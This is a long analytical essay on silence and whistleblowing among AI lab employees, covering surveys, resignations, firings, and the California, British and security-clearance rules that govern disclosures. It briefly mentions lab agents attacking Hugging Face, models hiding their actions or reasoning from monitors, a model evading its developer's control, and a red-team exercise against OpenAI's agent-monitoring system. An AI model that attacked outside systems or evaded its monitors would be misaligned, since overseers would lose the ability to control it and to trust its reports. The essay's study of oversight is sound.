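Even without loyalty screening, many employees do not tell managers about problems. For *An exploratory study of employee silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people in industries such as finance and advertising, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. In a survey of more than 1,000 Americans for Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), one in three said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

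Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behavior. *Whistleblowing in organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 26 samples with 18,781 participants and found that personal traits and workplace conditions were more strongly related to the intention to blow the whistle than to doing so. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that people speak up mainly when they expect it to make a difference and hold back mainly when they feel unsafe, so speaking up and keeping quiet are not simple opposites. The same researcher might, for example, sign a public petition but say nothing about a colleague's risky experiment.

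### Silence at the AI labs

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Movchan Agency survey that gives the highest figure for AI workers. It found that 82% had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity. The question covered concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety, and "AI workers" is a much broader group than staff at frontier labs. The 82% is slightly below Milliken's figure for ordinary workers. The two surveys asked different questions, but the comparison gives no reason to think people at AI companies are unusually silent.

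An anonymous survey of employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI may provide better evidence about the labs. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, designed it with Coventry University. It covers what stops people from speaking up and how companies deal with concerns, and includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to exclude impostors. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but would make it hard to compare labs. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not intend to rank companies.

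In the meantime, interviews provide some evidence. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to the labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" and thought dismissal less likely. These accounts describe expectations, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing group may be more worried than their colleagues. At least one company has also made such research harder. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees about internal reporting channels.

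Two years before the attack on Sam Altman's home, some lab employees were already keeping quiet for fear of losing influence. Gladstone AI, which wrote a report on AI risk for the US State Department, spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of the leading labs. Perrigo (2024) reports in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* that many of those who shared concerns in private believed they would lose their say in future decisions if they went public. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. He told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. In his account, the pressure came from people protecting the company's image, not from security staff.

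In September 2026 the New York Times reported on emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. They sent the warnings months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly to release the models on time. The two employees told the newspaper that OpenAI added no security measures, according to DT Next, which republished the article. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company took every report seriously and had internal channels for safety concerns.

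This is evidence of neglect, but it does not show that OpenAI distrusted its safety staff. The article does not mention any punishment of the two employees. OpenAI responded similarly to outsiders who reported ordinary software bugs. After Hacktron reported its break-in, the company's head of information security called the effort "pretty sad", though he later apologised and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Haste and defensiveness are enough to explain both cases, without any suspicion of people who fear extinction. But Sherf and colleagues' findings suggest that being ignored could still teach employees not to raise concerns next time.

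OpenAI's researchers had more success in late September, when the company cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of security concerns they had raised. Earlier cases at other companies are also mildly encouraging. AIWI examined six cases of named AI whistleblowers, all of whom tried internal channels before going outside, and found that each case led to some change at the company. At Microsoft, for example, Shane Jones warned that an image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures. Microsoft kept selling the product but later updated some of its safety features. However, a list of named whistleblowers leaves out people who complained, got nowhere and gave up.

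Lab employees were speaking publicly more often five months after the attack on Altman's home. The trigger was Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation in early September, which staff at several labs discussed in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times article syndicated in The Irish Times and based partly on interviews with a dozen employees, reports that one Anthropic colleague wrote approvingly that "Jacob took the group chat public". Within days, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind publicly warned that AI might kill everyone, and Julie Steele of OpenAI called for companies to slow down. Some employees urged their executives to pause.

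Twelve current and former lab employees also appeared in video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that figure absurdly high. Palisade concedes that its interviewees are not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Even so, the willingness of named employees to say such things on camera is hard to reconcile with a general fear that labs would treat them as potential attackers.

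OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang may have changed this. The three feared that former colleagues would keep quiet, and wrote in their letter that staff were now "unclear on where they stand", as Engadget reported. Wang told remaining staff that they "could be next" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a public reply printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI described daily debates that are "often spirited and highly critical" and promised to forgive honest mistakes.

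Neither side has measured the effect. The three dismissed researchers were no longer inside the company, and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports their claim as a fear about what had happened to OpenAI's culture. Their former colleagues, who would know best, had not commented publicly, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. They may have been frightened, followed a lawyer's advice, or thought they knew too little to take sides. A first step would be to count how many OpenAI employees criticised the company under their own names in the months before and after the dismissals. If criticism fell at OpenAI but held steady at Anthropic, the researchers' claim would look much stronger.

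In November, Google DeepMind staff complained about legally binding limits on what they can say, which apply regardless of their beliefs. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration with these limits in the London office. Researchers bound by nondisclosure agreements want permission to discuss AI's risks in public, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Such contracts can silence a worried employee as effectively as suspicion can, and companies use them even when nobody has attacked the company.

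### Why people have left

The evidence that safety staff have left is better than the evidence about why. By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused employees had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). They left well before the attack of April 2026, so the attack cannot explain their departures. Nobody has published a comparable figure for 2026, or compared the departures of worried staff with those of colleagues doing similar work. The people behind the two best-known resignations of September and October 2026 did give reasons.

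Coxon had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had added to his fear that companies were developing models faster than they could control them. He described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft its framework for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. He explained his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, objecting to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing a system, finding its faults and strengthening the safeguards. In his view, this guarantees occasional failures, which grow with the models' abilities. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with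 slower planning and layers of backup, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

Robinson also believed that research on making models follow human intentions was falling behind the models' capabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. He considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were too busy developing and testing models to have much time for such fundamental changes. He decided he could do more from outside, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. After leaving, he told a reporter that the voluntary White House accord was "no substitute for hard law", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to*. OpenAI responded to his essay by saying that it pauses training or holds back models when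 it needs to slow down.

In these accounts, neither man said he left because colleagues suspected him, because of a security review or because he feared violence. People don't always give every reason for leaving a job, but both men were publicly criticising their former employers and had little cause to hide such treatment. Their explanations fit Robinson's complaint about culture and speed much better than the prediction that labs would push out staff who share an attacker's fears. If anything, Coxon's resignation made other worried employees more willing to talk.

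### Who applies

Suspicion could do the most damage by deterring people from applying. A graduate student who expects a lab to distrust her can take another job, and no manager will ever know that she considered applying. The historical evidence for this is only indirect. In the survey of Chinese-American academics, 86% thought it had become harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier. That figure reflects their impressions, and visa rules and the pandemic would also have made recruiting harder.

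There are no published measurements for AI labs. A fall in applications from researchers worried about AI risks would not prove that screening deterred them, because many might stay away from a company they think reckless. Others apply because they want to reduce the risks. Nanda said in his Palisade interview that he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced them. A useful study would ask qualified researchers why they decided against a lab job, and compare those who decided before April 2026 with those who decided later. The labs could help by releasing anonymous figures on how many candidates from safety research they interview, how many they reject at the security check, and how many turn down an offer.

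## What the law and company rules allow

Labs have wide freedom to decide whom they employ. California law presumes that either side can end a job at any time, and the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. An employee who believes her lab pushed her out for her opinions therefore has to identify a specific law the lab broke, and California has several that might help her. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based and other labs have offices, protects some beliefs more directly.

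### Political activity in California

Two sections of the California Labor Code, both from 1937, come closest to banning ideological vetting. Section 1101 forbids employers to adopt or enforce any "rule, regulation, or policy" that keeps employees out of politics or tends to control their political activities or affiliations (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1101*). Section 1102 forbids threatening to fire employees to influence their political activity (Counsel Stack, *California § 1102*).

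California's Supreme Court held in *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979) that these sections are not confined to party politics, according to an opinion by the California Attorney General. The court's definition of political activity, quoted in Plaintiff Magazine's *Let's talk politics*, requires support for a cause and "some degree of action to promote the acceptance thereof by other persons". Signing "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for a government policy, easily meets this definition. A researcher who privately expects AI to kill everyone but never mentions it has taken no such action, so the law may protect her less than a colleague who campaigns.

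Much depends on the employer's motive. Plaintiff Magazine explains that a neutral policy might survive in court, while one that seems intolerant of a particular viewpoint is more likely to fail. A lab could forbid all employees to discuss unreleased models in public, but it would have a weak case if it disciplined only those who called for a pause when discussing them. In *Couch v. Morgan Stanley*, federal courts sided with a firm that had made a financial adviser choose between his job and elected office, because the firm objected to the demands on his time.

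Quiet discrimination is harder to challenge. SHRM's *Political Protections in California Workplaces* notes that some courts want evidence of an actual rule or policy. A manager who passes over one worried employee for promotion may leave no such evidence. Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester* says that two other sections protect lawful conduct outside working hours, though an employer may act if the conduct seriously disrupts its business. California appeal courts have read one of them, section 96(k), as a way to enforce rights that exist elsewhere in the law, so it may add little protection.

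### Private messages and background checks

Section 980 of the Labor Code, created by the California Legislature's *AB 1844* (2012), bars an employer from asking an employee or applicant for the password to a personal social media account, or asking her to open the account in its presence. The law defines "social media" broadly enough to include text messages and email, and therefore an app like Signal.

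An exception for investigations allows the employer to ask an employee to "divulge" personal messages if it reasonably believes they are relevant to an inquiry into misconduct or lawbreaking, according to the legal reference site FindLaw. The employer may use the messages only for that inquiry and related proceedings, according to CalChamber's *Restricted Access to Personal Social Media Account*.

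OpenAI's request to see three researchers' Signal chats could fall within this exception if its investigators reasonably believed that the chats were relevant to the leak. There is some doubt about whether investigators could require the researchers to log in. CalChamber reads the exception as allowing this, but the statute mentions only divulging. An employee could divulge the relevant messages by handing over copies, without letting an investigator scroll through the rest of her phone.

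The exception covers workplace investigations but probably not general checks on applicants, according to Winston & Strawn's *California Social Media Law Likely Does Not Protect Background Checks* (2013). A recruiter can read an applicant's public posts about extinction but should not ask to see her private Discord messages. Enforcement is weak, however, because the law does not require the state's Labor Commissioner to investigate violations.

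If a lab hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant, another California law may require it to disclose the inquiry, get her written permission and let her request a copy of the report. That would make it risky to have the firm look into her friends in activist groups. Just Security cites a specialist in economic espionage who told senators that the law can also prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would have to share the assessment with the person they suspect.

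### Which dangers an employee may report, and to whom

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a violation of the law, provided she tells a government agency, a manager with authority over her or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law, as published by FindLaw, also forbids retaliation because the employer believes that an employee "may disclose" such information. A lab could therefore violate the section by removing a worried researcher because it expected her to report lawbreaking to the state, even if she had not yet reported anything. The clause would not protect her if the lab feared that she would go to a newspaper.

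In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a worker had complained to the boss who was breaking the law. The California Supreme Court held that telling an employer about a violation it already knows of still counts as disclosing it. At a lab where dozens of people have seen the same alarming test result, this prevents managers from arguing that the employee who complained disclosed nothing.

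Section 1102.5 has a serious gap for AI, because a model that might kill thousands of people may not break any law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, partly fills it. Under the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but it does not have to involve a violation of law.

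The definitions are narrow. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury. A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. FindLaw lists three kinds of qualifying incident: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

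SB 53's whistleblower protections probably cover most safety researchers. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the definition of a covered employee might even include everyone who works on information security, since they address the risk of stolen model weights, but courts may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of the bill protected more people.

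The word "specific" may exclude more complaints than the threshold of 50 people does. A researcher with logs of a particular model hiding its actions from its monitors has a strong claim, but a judge may find nothing specific in a colleague's belief that the whole industry is leading humanity to extinction, even though that describes a much greater danger.

Neither law protects an employee for telling a third-party evaluator such as METR. SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and colleagues who have the power to investigate or fix the problem, and a non-profit that inspects models under contract is none of these. SB 53 also does not explicitly protect warnings to the public, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes it as protecting employees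 who warn the public. LawAI points out that evaluators who make their own reports have no protection from retaliation either.

British whistleblowing law is more flexible about who can receive a disclosure. It covers danger to even one person's health or safety, and in limited circumstances it protects a disclosure to an outsider. For that protection, the employee must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must usually have raised the matter internally first or have good reason to expect punishment or a cover-up.

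| Recipient | California section 1102.5 | SB 53, for covered employees | British whistleblowing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager or internal investigator | Yes, for a breach of law | Yes, for a breach of SB 53 or a specific catastrophic danger | Yes |
| Government | Yes, any government or law-enforcement agency | Yes, the state Attorney General or a federal authority | Yes, the regulator prescribed for the subject |
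| A third-party evaluator | No | No | Only in limited circumstances |
| A journalist or the public | No | No | Only in limited circumstances |

California's Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching trade-secret confidentiality. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exclusion. A 2016 federal law also gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee who has details of a worrying model design is therefore much safer taking them to a lawyer than to an evaluator, even if the evaluator would understand them better.

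SB 53 helps an employee whose case reaches court. Once she shows that her protected report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters when, for example, someone reported a danger and also used an unapproved app. A judge deciding whether to order temporary relief must also consider the chilling effect on other employees. But the civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. Damages and bad publicity are a stronger deterrent for companies this large.

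### Speaking together, and the bills in Congress

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Two researchers who jointly objected to searches of their personal phones would have a good claim. If they jointly warned that a model could kill millions, their claim would be weaker, because the board that enforces the act usually asks whether employees were defending their own interests as workers. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), it refused to protect nursing-home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, since it found they had acted for the residents.

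Lab employees could reply that an uncontrolled model would endanger them too, but a danger they share with everyone else is not obviously a working condition. The act also excludes supervisors, so it does not protect many senior researchers who manage a team.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further than SB 53. It would cover contractors and former employees, and people could report both dangers to the public and security weaknesses that might let foreign entities steal AI technology. It could cover a complaint like Leopold Aschenbrenner's about Chinese infiltration. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

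If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Grassley, a Republican, can therefore expect to lose the Judiciary Committee chair that helped him promote the bill.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the present rules. It would move California's frontier-safety law, SB 53, to the federal level, according to a sponsor's office cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It would also require outside review of the largest developers, which the final version of SB 53 does not. Anyone comparing the two would need to check whether California's whistleblower protection survives, because outside reviewers depend partly on employees who are willing to talk.

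### When British law protects a belief

Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate against staff or applicants because of a religious or philosophical belief. The usual test for a philosophical belief comes from *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at a property company, claimed that it had selected him for redundancy because of his convictions about climate change. An appeal tribunal held that such a conviction could qualify if the person genuinely holds it and it meets four further conditions:

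- It is a belief, and more than an opinion based on the information currently available.
- It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It is cogent, serious, cohesive and important.
- It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

British tribunals do not appear to have ruled on whether fear of AI catastrophe counts as a protected belief. The fear plainly concerns something weighty, and it closely resembles Nicholson's case, which also relied on scientific predictions of disaster. The main obstacle is the condition about opinions. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and says she would halve it if a new monitoring technique worked, is behaving as a good scientist should, but she is also describing an opinion based on current information.

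A safety researcher's claim would be stronger if she relied on a moral conviction, such as that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's survival, and could show that this conviction affected how she lived. Nicholson said his beliefs had changed how he travelled and what he ate. The researcher might point to a better-paid job she had refused.

A protected belief does not excuse everything an employee does because of it. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that an employer who dismisses someone for expressing a belief in an objectionable way must show that its response was proportionate. A London lab could therefore discipline a researcher for publishing secrets, but it would find it hard to justify dismissing her for a pessimistic interview. If a tribunal decided that her views were opinions rather than a protected belief, she might still be able to claim unfair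 dismissal. Employees normally need a minimum period of service to bring that claim, but not if they were dismissed for their political opinions or affiliation.

### How security clearances treat belief and association

A lab employee who needs access to classified government information must get a security clearance, as an employee of a weapons manufacturer would. Officials decide whether to grant one using the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which took effect in 2017. Most of the guidelines concern conduct or vulnerability, such as debt, drug use and mishandling of protected information, but some cover beliefs and associations.

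The guideline on allegiance covers support for sabotage or terrorism, and "association or sympathy" with people who commit such acts or who use violence to stop others from exercising their legal rights. It does not list fear of AI, but it could cover friendship with someone who praises firebombing. Officials must allow for innocent explanations, such as that a person joined a group for its lawful aims without knowing about its unlawful ones. Another guideline covers paid or voluntary work for organisations that analyse or publish material on protected technology, so a researcher who advised an AI safety group in her spare time might have to report it.

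Officials deciding whether to grant a security clearance consider the whole person, but they must resolve doubts in favour of national security. Courts rarely question their decisions, because the US Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance. Officials can therefore act on suspicion more freely than employers can under Californian employment law.

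No published plan would require clearances for lab staff in general. The "clearance levels" Anthropic proposed in 2024 were the company's own tiers of access. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 offered willing companies help with vetting, which is less than a clearance. Just Security's proposal to adapt SEAD 4 for the most sensitive jobs would go further. The proposal does not mention SEAD 4's allegiance guideline, the one most likely to apply to an employee's sympathies, but a lab that adopted all of SEAD 4 would adopt that guideline too.

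Just Security also suggests that the government keep sensitive information to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access. That would protect intelligence sources, but a researcher could lose the access she needs for her work without her or her manager learning why, much as federal employees in the 1940s could not learn who had informed on them.

### Three invented employees

Maya, a researcher, says on television that AI may kill everyone and that the government should slow it down. In California this looks like political activity, so her lab cannot have a policy against people who say it. The lab can require her to make clear that she is not speaking for the company. She is not a whistleblower, because the public is not a protected recipient and she has disclosed no specific danger. If she worked in London, she might also argue that her belief is protected. Her statement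 would not count against her under SEAD 4.

Owen sends an evaluator details of an unreleased model's design without permission because he thinks the design will make the model impossible to monitor. Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects him, even if his warning is accurate. If he had sent the same details to the Attorney General, SB 53 might well have protected him. In London, he would have an arguable case if he had first warned his managers and they had ignored him. In a security clearance decision, his unauthorised disclosure would probably matter more than his reasons.

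Owen's best defence in California might be to show that the lab warned other employees who did the same thing, but did not dismiss them. If a product engineer kept her job after sending similar details to a supplier, Owen could argue that the lab dismissed him for his campaigning, not for the disclosure. He would need the lab's disciplinary records to prove it, and he could get them only by suing.

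If Lena praises a man who has attacked an executive and writes that others should follow his example, her lab can suspend and investigate her. It would be acting to protect its staff, as California expects employers to do. Since 2024, the state has also required them to keep a written plan for preventing workplace violence. British law is unlikely to protect a belief in such violence, and under SEAD 4 her words could count as sympathy with it. If she had written only that she understood why the man was afraid, the lab would have a reason to talk to her but hardly any reason to dismiss her.

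### Company rules that reduce guesswork

Company rules can settle some questions that the statutes leave open, but they can also make matters worse, as OpenAI's exit agreements did until 2024. In May that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he stood to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within days, the company told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

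In June 2024, current and former lab employees published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signers asked companies to stop using contracts to suppress criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after every other route had failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets until then.

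California has since adopted part of this programme. SB 53 forbids contracts that block protected disclosures and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include an independent organisation or, as a last resort, the public. Labs can fill those gaps themselves. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

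The October 2026 arrangements with METR come close to providing the independent organisation the signers wanted. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR employees working inside Anthropic can publish assessments without its approval, though the company can remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can publicly disagree with a removal without revealing the content, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

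The list of what Anthropic employees may not share with METR reduces guesswork for them more than any of the statutes do. But the arrangement covers only the top tier of Anthropic's outside evaluators. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish, so employees still have to know which organisation they are dealing with.

OpenAI's arrangement was narrower. METR lists a project in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. On 9 October, OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express. Those contracts could list which subjects and apps are allowed. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. A written list would help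 them whether or not the dismissals were fair.

OpenAI also made redactions, which are less troubling if readers know whether they matter to the conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Labs could agree to a similar statement in every review.

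The exclusion of model architecture is harder to work around. An Anthropic employee who worries that a design would hide a model's reasoning cannot take the details to METR, but she can take them to a manager or, if she meets the conditions of SB 53, to the Attorney General, whose office may have nobody able to judge them. A lab could narrow this gap by letting one or two evaluators inspect designs on its premises, with no right to copy or publish them.

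Evaluators can also reduce the risk. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes background checks, six levels of confidentiality, and training in which staff practise answering awkward questions. Only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can see its output. Leaks are still possible, and a security team may reasonably object that every extra organisation gives competitors another place to steal secrets from.

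### Keeping safety reports away from the insider-risk team

SB 53 requires a large developer to let covered employees report dangers anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. But the law does not specify who should run the reporting channel. LawAI warns that employees may stay silent if it is run by the company's lawyers or by an executive they might want to accuse. Nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which may be easy when few employees are eligible to report.

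An insider-risk team would be a poor choice to receive safety complaints. Its job is to notice unhappy employees with unusual access, and an employee who has just filed a complaint about a dangerous model fits that description. An analyst who saw her complaint beside her download history might treat the complaint itself as a warning sign. A separate office that answered to independent directors could assess the danger without adding her name to a security file.

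Security staff have good objections to completely separating safety reports from security investigations. A thief who expected to be caught could file a safety report first and claim that any investigation was retaliation. A report might also contain the only clue to a theft, or to a colleague's plan to hurt someone, and investigators might not see it for days. Investigators who cannot see the reports may also suspect the wrong person, such as an employee who copied files to support a complaint.

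SB 53 partly addresses the first objection, because it lets a developer discipline an employee for conduct unrelated to her report even while a court temporarily protects her. To address the other objections, the reporting office could pass on evidence of theft or a threat to life immediately, and otherwise keep reports to itself. Before the company disciplined anyone for mishandling information, someone outside the security team could check whether that person had an open report and whether the files were part of that report.

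LawAI points out that an employee may use SB 53's internal channel if she honestly believes there is a danger, but can sue for retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for that belief. If the company reveals her identity and her fear was honest but poorly founded, the law's whistleblower section gives her no claim. A lab could close that gap by adding one sentence to its own policy, promising not to punish any report made in good faith.
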